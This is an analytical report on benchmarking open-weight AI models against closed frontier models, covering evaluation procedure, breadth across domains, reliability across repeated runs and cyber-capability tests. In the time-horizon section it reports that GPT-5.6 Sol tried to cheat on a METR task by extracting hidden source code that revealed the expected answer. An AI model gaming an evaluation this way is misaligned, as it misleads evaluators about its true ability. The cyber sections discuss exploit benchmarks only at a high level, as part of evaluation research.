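CAISI also has a conflict of interest, because it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 press release, quotes the US Commerce Secretary as saying that the evaluation made it clear that "American AI dominates". It also describes CAISI as a key part of the effort to secure American leadership in AI. CAISI's tests of foreign models therefore need checking, just as a company's tests of a rival's product would.

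The tests are easier to defend than the press release. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report are public, and so are the model's weights, so sceptics in China can rerun most of the evaluation. CAISI has also published results unfavourable to American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests, and it was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

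The choice of benchmarks is the weaker point. Committing to a suite in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping tests after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the suite a fair sample of what people use models for. CAISI weights its five domains equally. The security challenges and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were each the only test of V4 Pro in their domain, so each counted for a fifth of the result, while PortBench counted for a tenth. These three tests, which showed the large gaps, were a third of the benchmarks but had half the weight. An evaluator who gave less weight to the security challenges and puzzles could have found a shorter lag in the same data.

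In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) made a related criticism a few days before V4 Pro came out, arguing that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities the models differ in. This also matters for claims about trends. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) summarise CAISI's V4 Pro result as a gap that is widening over time. But CAISI's suite has changed. The table of capability results for GLM-5.2 leaves out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and adds ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on a web browser's code. GLM-5.2 trailed the model it matched by six months, while V4 Pro trailed the model it matched by eight, and some of that difference could come from the change of tests.

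Private companies that write tests can also have ties to the leading laboratories. OpenAI developed both FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, which CAISI used to compare OpenAI's models with others. In AA-Briefcase, the judges are all models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses three judges so that no single developer's model can skew the grades towards its own family, but none of the judges is Chinese. This probably made little difference in October to the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5, which had similar scores on that part of the index. It could matter more for another pair of models, and adding a Chinese judge would be an inexpensive way to check.

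There is also no reason to assume that closed models' scores are clean. Their developers have more money to spend on practice tasks and the same reasons to want a high score. The forum study nevertheless speculates that the gap is even wider on real work than on private tests, because large closed laboratories have more business customers to learn from and depend less on benchmarks. Opus 4.8's large drop on PortBench is a reason to apply the same check to every model, including the leaders.

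### A procedure for an evaluator

Before running any tests, the evaluator should fix and write down the benchmarks, their weights, the models to compare, the reasoning effort, the token budgets, the prompts, and the size of gap that would change the verdict. Publishing this list with a date prevents later disputes about whether the evaluator picked tests to suit the answer. Every model should get either the same neutral prompt or its developer's recommended one. If only one model gets special treatment, the evaluator should report its score both with and without it, as CAISI could have done for GLM-5.2 in mathematics.

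Next, the evaluator should reproduce at least one score that the developer has published. A result several points too low usually means a mistake in the set-up, which the evaluator should fix before running other tests. A saturated multiple-choice test is a weak check, so the evaluator should include one test with long tasks that require tools, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' result on that test was within 2 points of Moonshot AI's, which suggests that the set-up worked and that Moonshot AI hadn't exaggerated its score.

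A buyer can take fresh tasks from its own recent work, choosing jobs that it finished after the model's release and never put online. Ideally, each should resemble a task in the public suite, so that the two sets differ only in whether a developer could have seen them. The sets also need to be large. If two models each attempt n public and n fresh tasks, the difference between their drops in score from public to fresh tasks has a standard error of up to 1/√n. With 100 tasks in each set, this is 10 percentage points, so one model has to drop by about 20 points more than the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 400 tasks in each set, a difference of about 10 points is enough. The evaluator should run open-weight models on its own machines and use closed models only under terms that forbid the provider to keep the tasks.

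The last step is to compare the drop across models, because a single model's score may drop simply because the fresh tasks are harder. The comparison should include at least one model of similar ability from a different developer, since weaker models tend to fall further when tasks get harder. GPT-5.4 mini is a suitable comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Between SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, the odds of success fell by a factor of 3.9 for GPT-5.4 mini and 3.6 for V4 Pro, so an evaluator would have no grounds to accuse DeepSeek of training for SWE-Bench. If V4 Pro's odds had fallen tenfold, the evaluator should have discounted its public coding scores and looked more closely at its other public scores. In either case, the evaluator should use the score on the fresh tasks to decide how near the model is to the frontier.

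## Checking breadth across domains

Fresh coding tasks can confirm that a model's coding score is real, but they can't show how well it does physics. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when it came out in October 2026, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Days later, Astra was 11 points ahead on version 5 of the index, partly because it is much better at a new science test. Which of the two is nearer the frontier depends on how much each kind of work counts, so an evaluator should look at the separate scores before combining them.

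### Why breadth belongs in the standard

A general-purpose model has to be useful to people who don't yet know what they will ask it to do. Many jobs also span several domains, and weakness in one can ruin the whole job. Suppose a job has four steps, each in a different domain, and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on three steps and 40% on the fourth finishes about 29% of such jobs. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on every step finishes about 41%, although its average success rate is only 2.5 points higher.

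A buyer with one kind of task can ignore most of this. K3.1 Pro may be the best model on the market for a firm that only wants help at the command line. That would make it a leading coding model, which is a narrower claim than calling it a frontier model.

### Choosing domains and tests

A reasonable list of domains is coding, science, mathematics, specialised knowledge, office work, long documents, images, languages and computer security (usually called "cyber"). Each needs at least one test that the best models still often fail. CAISI reported results by domain for Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the model scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The model may have been closer to GPT-5 in knowledge than in cyber, but MMLU-Pro was too easy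 to confirm this, since all seven models in the comparison scored between 85% and 91%.

Two tests per domain are safer than one, because many benchmarks have faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, in its latest round of reviews, verified one benchmark, marked three as flawed and lacked the information to judge four others.

In some domains, the percentage of right answers isn't enough to judge a model. A knowledge test should also measure hallucination, which is when a model confidently gives a false answer. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis calculates an index from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining to answer. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong scores 20. A model that gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40, scores 40, even though it answers fewer questions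 correctly.

A model can score well on a multilingual exam and still answer political questions differently depending on the language. Kimi K2 Thinking was only 4.5 points behind GPT-5 on one such exam, MMMLU, but CAISI also found that the model was highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

A domain score can also hide differences within the domain. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 second on AA-Briefcase, its private test of long office projects. K3 scored 1754 for analytical quality, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 1744, but 1471 for presentation, compared with 1660 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, K3's spreadsheets and slides would look better than Sol's about a quarter of the time. This gap would matter more to a consultancy than to an accounts department.

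### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives two sets of October scores, one from the developer and an independent set from Artificial Analysis, which had not yet moved to version 5 of its index. Franzen's comparison has no Astra scores for those tests.

| Kind of work | Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
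|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding at the command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | Moonshot AI |
| Extended coding | SWE-Marathon | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 | Moonshot AI |
| Scientific computing | Terminal-Bench-Science | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | Moonshot AI |
| Financial documents | OfficeQA Pro v2 | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 | Moonshot AI |
| 3D objects from images | BenchCAD, with tools | 92.7 | 96.2 | 95.9 | Moonshot AI |
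| Mixed long tasks | Agents' Last Exam | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 | Moonshot AI |
| Research physics | CritPt | 25 | 32 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| Specialised knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam | 52 | 61 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| Business software | AutomationBench-AA | 73 | 70 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| Professional documents | GDP.pdf | 31 | 26 | – | Artificial Analysis |

K3.1 Pro matches or beats Opus 5.5 in coding, business automation and documents. It is behind in physics and specialised knowledge, and far behind both rivals in scientific computing. Moonshot AI's claim of "consistent gains in every domain" may be true, but a model can improve in every domain and still be 30 points behind in one.

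Moonshot AI's six rows compare scores obtained under different conditions. *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company ran its own model at maximum effort, mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It took its rivals' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' publications and its own runs. On OfficeQA Pro v2, it gave zero to any rival's run that looked up the reference answers online. The rule is sensible, but Moonshot stood to gain from applying it, and K3.1 Pro leads Opus 5.5 on that test by only 2.2 points.

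The evidence for the large gap in scientific computing is stronger. A developer has no reason to exaggerate its own model's weakness, and Artificial Analysis later found nearly the same gap. Its scores for the three models were each 4 or 5 points lower than Moonshot AI's, so the differences between the models hardly changed.

The table has no row for mathematics, languages or hallucination, and cyber needs separate treatment. Mathematics is the most worrying omission, because The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 lagged far behind the leading models in it despite high general scores. None of the ten tests in the index at K3.1 Pro's launch was devoted to mathematics, although Humanity's Last Exam has some mathematical questions. An evaluator should leave the score for a missing domain blank and say so, because filling it with the model's average would assume the breadth that the profile is meant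 to check.

### Turning a profile into a verdict

Any of three rules can turn a model's profile into a verdict. The first takes the model's mean distance from the best score, the second takes its largest distance, and the third counts the tests on which it comes within a set distance of the best, here 5 points. The best score on a test is the highest of the three models' scores. Six of the tests have scores for all three models, so every rule can be applied to each model.

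| Rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the best | 5.7 points | 2.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Largest distance | 30.0 points | 5.4 points | 10.0 points |
| Tests within 5 points of the best | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

K3.1 Pro's mean score is only slightly below Astra's, so it would be odd to call one a frontier model and not the other. Judging the models by their worst test makes K3.1 Pro clearly the weakest of the three, while counting the tests within 5 points ties it with Opus 5.5 and puts it ahead of Astra. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore get it by choosing the rule after seeing the scores.

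The mean suits a user whose tasks are separate, so that a good result on one makes up for a bad result on another. But the mean depends on which tests the evaluator included. Two of the six are coding tests and only one is a science test. If the two coding tests count as one in the average, K3.1 Pro's mean distance rises to 6.8 points and Astra's falls to 4.1.

The worst-test rule suits jobs like the four-step example, but it is sensitive to chance. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the leader in ten domains, and each measured difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the model's worst result will be nearly 8 points behind the leader's. An evaluator should therefore allow a wider margin for the worst domain than for the others, and run a second test there before failing a model. K3.1 Pro's gap in science is too large to be explained by random error,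 and a second evaluator has already reproduced it.

Tier-one quality is defined as performance near the best across most kinds of task, so the most direct way to check for it is to count the domains in which a model is close to the best. But the count treats a 6-point miss and a 60-point miss the same, and it depends heavily on the limit set for how far a model can score below the best. With a 10-point limit, Opus 5.5 and Astra qualify on all six tests and K3.1 Pro still qualifies on five.

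With the four independent tests added, K3.1 Pro is ahead of Opus 5.5 or within 5 points of it on seven of the ten tests, and is 2.9 points behind on average. It does better on the independent tests (2.0 points behind) than on the ones Moonshot AI reported (3.5 points behind), mainly because the company published the poor science result. K3.1 Pro is more than 5 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam. This looks like one broad weakness in science and academic knowledge, and an evaluator who included more tests of that kind would get a much worse count without learning anything new about the model.

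Gaps in percentage points can also be misleading. K3.1 Pro is 3.5 points behind Opus 5.5 on BenchCAD and 9 points behind on Humanity's Last Exam. But if the scores are success rates, its odds of success are half of Opus 5.5's on BenchCAD and about 70% of Opus 5.5's on Humanity's Last Exam. K3.1 Pro could therefore pass a limit based on odds on Humanity's Last Exam but fail it on BenchCAD, where the gap in points is smaller.

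No rule should require a model to lead on every test. On these six tests, K3.1 Pro came first on three, Opus 5.5 on two and Astra on one. Even a rule that let a model trail the leader by up to 5 points on each test would exclude all three. Closed models can have large weak spots, too. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists results for sudo L7, a set of 60 tasks that test whether coding agents have the judgement of a very senior engineer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, Opus 5.5 scored 45.6% and Astra scored 31.1%. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, and Google's closed model Gemini 4 Argon scored within a point of that.

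That result also suggests a weakness that K3.1 Pro's high coding scores don't show. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has strict automatic tests for each task, while sudo L7 includes cases where technically correct code still shouldn't be released. Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks and fell short where the work needed broader judgement. They also report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Eleven tasks with one attempt each are a small sample, and Epoch published the results on the day K3.1 Pro came out. But a profile made up only of tasks with clear answers probably makes all models look broader than they are.

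A practical rule is that a frontier model must score within 10 points of the best model in most domains and within a looser limit, perhaps 20 points, in all of them. These limits are arbitrary, but the two closed models that nearly everyone accepts as frontier models meet them, and small weaknesses don't disqualify a model. K3.1 Pro meets the first requirement but fails the second because of its score in scientific computing. For a short verdict, "near the frontier except in science" is more useful than yes or no.

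### One lagging domain

Open-weight models as a group have lagged in cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from security tests. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart report that among closed models, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, and Opus 5.5 and Astra had both reached 171 by October.

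The overall lag seems to be shorter. In May, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged four months since January, with a gap of 8 points. The cyber lag would then be two or three months longer, but the two estimates cover different periods, and Epoch cautions that some of its cyber scores are based on only a few tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the cyber lag separately and in July put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10. The low and high figures reflect two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as a February model on narrow security tasks, but only as well as a model from the previous November on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack over many steps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences.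 Mythos 5 represents the closed frontier of June, so K3.1 Pro was about four months behind when it came out and five when its weights became public.

A model with a lag of this size in one domain should still count as a frontier model. Even seven months is well within the one-year limit that auditors use, and "most kinds of task" allows an exception. A buyer who wants a model for security work should be stricter. The lag is also a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

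A frontier model is a single model, so its profile has to consist of its own scores. GLM-5.3's cyber score and K3.1 Pro's coding score together don't show that any one open-weight model is strong in both domains, although a buyer can use different models for separate tasks. The best scores in each domain are a useful common standard for comparing models, but no real model should be expected to match them all, because they combine the strengths of different models, such as Opus 5.5 and Astra. The best scores also change over time. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index, 5 points above October's joint leaders.

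### A skill reduced on purpose

Moonshot AI deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before releasing its weights. Maier writes that the company noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily with more post-training. It traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

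Moonshot used an internal test to measure the effect of the cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The released model still solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts, though the share of unsolved tasks doubled. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

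These figures are hard to compare with anyone else's. The test is probably easier than some public ones, since NIST reports that K3 never achieved the same kind of break-in in 41 attempts on ExploitBench. By Moonshot AI's count, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro scored above its open-weight rival before the cuts and below it afterward. But Franzen reports that the released K3.1 Pro scored 64% on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, while an October version of V4.1 Flash scored 57%. AISI's tests are independent evidence of what the released model can do, but they can't confirm how much the cuts removed, because that would require testing the version Moonshot AI kept.

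For a buyer, the label should describe what the released model can do, not what its developer could have made it do, because nobody outside the company can use the unreleased version. Giving credit for a missing ability would also invite abuse. Any developer with a weak domain could say that it had held back on purpose, and few would publish a comparison as specific as Moonshot AI's. A government estimating what Chinese laboratories can build has good reason to use the 90.5% figure instead, if it trusts that figure.

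A closed model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one once its developer turns the safeguards off. K3.1 Pro had less opportunity to learn the skill because training data was removed, so turning off safeguards would not restore it. Someone could still train the downloaded weights on security data and perhaps recover some of the missing ability. A regulator concerned with risk should therefore test how easily that can be done and count the recovered ability, even though a buyer has no reason to.

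Judging only the released model can make the frontier label a small reward for releasing more dangerous models. If exploit-writing counts towards breadth, a developer that removes it for safety scores lower than one that doesn't. Evaluators can avoid this by testing defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws, for the quality profile and leaving the writing of attacks to the risk assessment. When a developer has deliberately weakened the cyber domain, evaluators should also report the verdict with and without it. Under the rule above, the verdict for K3.1 Pro is the same either way, because its gap in scientific computing exceeds the 20-point limit.

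## Checking consistency over repeated runs and long tasks

Most benchmark scores are averages. A model that scores 70% may solve the same 70% of the tasks every time, or it may solve each task on seven attempts out of ten. A buyer can learn which jobs to give the model only in the first case. Tier-one quality requires dependable performance, so an evaluator has to run the same tasks several times and check how consistent the results are on each one.

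### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let p be the chance that a model solves a particular task on one attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. The chance that all k attempts succeed is

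pass^k = p^k

| Chance on one attempt | At least once in 5 | Every time in 5 | At least once in 10 | Every time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% | Almost 100% | 3% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95% | Almost 100% | 90% |

A model with a 70% chance of completing a task on each attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it has only a 3% chance of succeeding all ten times. A programmer with good automatic tests can run the model five times and keep a version that passes, so the right measure is pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. A shop that lets the model issue refunds without review needs every refund to be right. A regulator assessing danger should look at pass@k even when a buyer should ignore it, because an attacker needs only one success.

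Developers' tables can mix the two kinds of score with ordinary averages. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reproduces Moonshot AI's table for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gives the model 63.0 on ZeroBench, a visual reasoning test, with the label "pass@5". A model with an 18% chance of success on each attempt would get that score if every task were equally hard and attempts were independent. The rivals' scores in the same row use the same measure, so the comparison between models is fair, but a user would see a lower success rate on a first try.

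Small error rates add up over a long task. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 90% of such jobs, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. A model with 99% accuracy per step can also reach 90% by noticing and fixing nine out of ten of its mistakes, so recovering from errors can matter as much as avoiding them.

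The same thing happens when an answer has to meet several requirements at once. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis credits only answers that satisfy every item on the grading list, and K3.1 Pro scored 31%. Moonshot AI reports that the model scored 85.7% on the same test with Python. The tools differed, and the scoring rules may have too. A model that meets each of eight requirements 86% of the time would meet all eight only about 30% of the time.

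### Why real errors are not independent

The formulas assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

That is an average of about 50%. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance on every attempt, six runs of each task (METR's usual number) would give at least one success on 98% of the tasks and six successes on 2%. With METR's split, the figures are about 67% and 33%. Evaluators therefore have to apply the formulas to each task separately and average the results. Applying them to a benchmark's average score overstates the share of tasks a model solves at least once and understates the share it solves every time.

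Retrying is less useful than the formula suggests, because some tasks are beyond the model. But a buyer who has seen a model do a routine job correctly many times has good reason to expect it to keep doing so. Errors can also repeat. A model that misreads a clause in a standard contract may misread it in all thousand copies, and another instance of the same model may approve the mistake.

Errors within a long task affect each other too. An early misunderstanding can ruin every later step, while a model that has understood the job may get through all of them. The 37% figure illustrates how errors compound and shouldn't be used to forecast the success rate of a real 100-step job.

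### The UK–US assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government evaluators, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* in July 2026, a week after Kimi K3 came out. It covers two tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

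K3 completed the exercise in 1 of 10 attempts, while the most capable models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for such work in June, reached step 11.

On average, K3 got 60% as far as the leaders, but it completed attacks only about a sixth as often. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at each step 95.8% of the time would get through 17 steps on average and complete all 32 about 25% of the time. At 99.3% per step, it would average 28.5 steps and complete the exercise 80% of the time. A difference of 3.5 percentage points per step would therefore more than triple the completion rate. The actual completion rates for K3 and the leaders were lower than these estimates, perhaps because a few steps are much harder than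 the others.

K3 would have ranked level with the leaders if the only measure were whether a model had ever completed the exercise. But ten attempts are too few for an exact comparison, because two equally good models would still show a gap as wide as 1 success to 6 about 6% of the time.

The other test, ExploitBench, supports the same conclusion. It uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each stage on the way to a full attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but its whole score was partial credit. It didn't reach the final stage on any task, while the most capable models reached it on about 20. A model that completed a third of the tasks and earned no credit on the others might have had a similar score, and it would have been far more dangerous.

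UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. The closed American models ran without their safeguards, as in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders. The figures also shouldn't be applied to K3.1 Pro, which UK AISI later found comparable to Claude Mythos 5.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

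METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It fits a curve to each model's results, relating task length to the model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. Models are often several times faster than people, so neither horizon measures how long the model itself works.

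Suppose a model's odds of success equal its 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours then has odds of 4 to 1 on a 2-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours, and its 99% horizon is under 5 minutes. Real curves can be steeper or flatter, but a buyer who needs very reliable work should expect a horizon much shorter than the widely reported 50% figure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

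A time horizon combines tasks that a model always solves with others that it never solves, as GPT-5's results show. An 80% horizon of 2 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model will complete any particular 2-hour job four times out of five.

Recent time-horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours, when it counted attempts at cheating as failures. In one such attempt, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. The lower figure is the better guide for a buyer, because real work seldom comes with a hidden answer. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, which makes any estimate in that range unstable.

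Two reanalyses give further reasons for caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide a model's horizon by 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so horizons are better evidence for the trend than for ranking two models whose horizons are close.

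METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In November, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models' abilities relevant to AI research. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can be left alone with work that needs judgement.

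### Work that somebody would accept

FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the code, would accept a model's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding models can already write working code and should now be tested on whether that code is good. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the earlier version graded changes using hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers, including whether the change breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

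杨 reports that maintainers score the changes themselves in version 2.0, but Artificial Analysis describes grading by tests and an AI judge with a set of criteria. The second account is probably accurate for the published scores, so those scores are probably estimates of what maintainers would decide. A change that fails any essential check gets zero, however good the rest is.

This stricter standard may help explain why K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about 20 points on FrontierCode but almost matched it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where passing the tests is enough. The tasks also differ, so code quality may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that code is finished because it passes the tests.

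Artificial Analysis runs each FrontierCode task three times and publishes the average. K3.1 Pro's score of 25.5% could mean that it solves the same quarter of the tasks every time. It could also mean that it has a 25.5% chance of solving each task, in which case it would solve fewer than 2% of them on all three attempts. The firm could settle this without more testing by publishing the share of tasks each model solved on all three attempts. It has already used a similar count to decide which CritPt questions to drop.

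The Remote Labor Index tests work further from software. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the best score had risen to 41.3% by November 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, so even these two frontier models fell short of the professional's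 work on about four projects in five. Consistency on this index also has to be judged relative to the leading models.

In the index, models' success rates also did not fall as projects took people longer. Models could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but finished other work in minutes that would take a person hours. Longer tasks are generally harder for models in coding, but a buyer can't assume that a model can handle short jobs of other kinds.

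The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge calibrated on older models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%, and it also more than doubled Opus 4.8's score. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

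### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) published the most thorough study of repeated runs, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded it five ways, changed the format of the data and tools, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

Their measure of outcome consistency scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three out of five. A model that failed every run of every task would get a perfect score, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy.

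Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only a little. Models that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but rewording the same instructions hurt some models' performance substantially more than others'.

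The newer models did break fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on the general assistant tasks, they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, which users need to know to decide what to check.

The study has limits that matter for judging open-weight models. All 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest were from the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 generation, and each benchmark used only one harness. The study shows that capability scores can't replace measurements of consistency, but it doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro is more or less consistent than its closed rivals.

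### The same weights on different hosts

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which removes the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next word, but results still varied. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server may group its calculations differently from a quiet one, and the resulting small difference can change one word and then the rest of the answer.

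An open-weight model's results can also vary between hosts, because many companies can run it. Hosts may store its parameters at different levels of precision. K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, as 问舟 notes, and about 1.4 terabytes if a host rounds them to 4 bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers. Hosts can also differ in how much text they let the model read or write, how they format messages, which reasoning effort they use, and how their software reads the model's requests to use tools. A low limit on output mostly harms tasks that need long reasoning, so a short trial might not reveal it.

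Evaluators pay attention to which service runs a model. Before testing an open-weight model, METR looks for a host with "stable, correct inference". Arena, which ranks models by how people use and judge them, had tested an image model through another firm's service. In August it replaced those scores with scores from the model's native service, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

To check a host, a buyer can run the same tasks there and on the developer's service, with identical prompts and settings. The buyer should also run the tasks twice on the developer's service to see how much results vary without a change of host. With 400 tasks attempted once on each host, the difference in success rates has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the check will reliably catch only large faults.

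To find smaller faults, the buyer can give both hosts the same text and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, if both hosts reveal them. Otherwise, it can count cut-off answers and badly formed tool requests. If a host's software garbles only 0.5% of tool requests, 39% of jobs with 100 requests will hit the fault at least once. The buyer should also ask which precision the host uses and repeat the check from time to time, because a host can change its software without changing the model's name.

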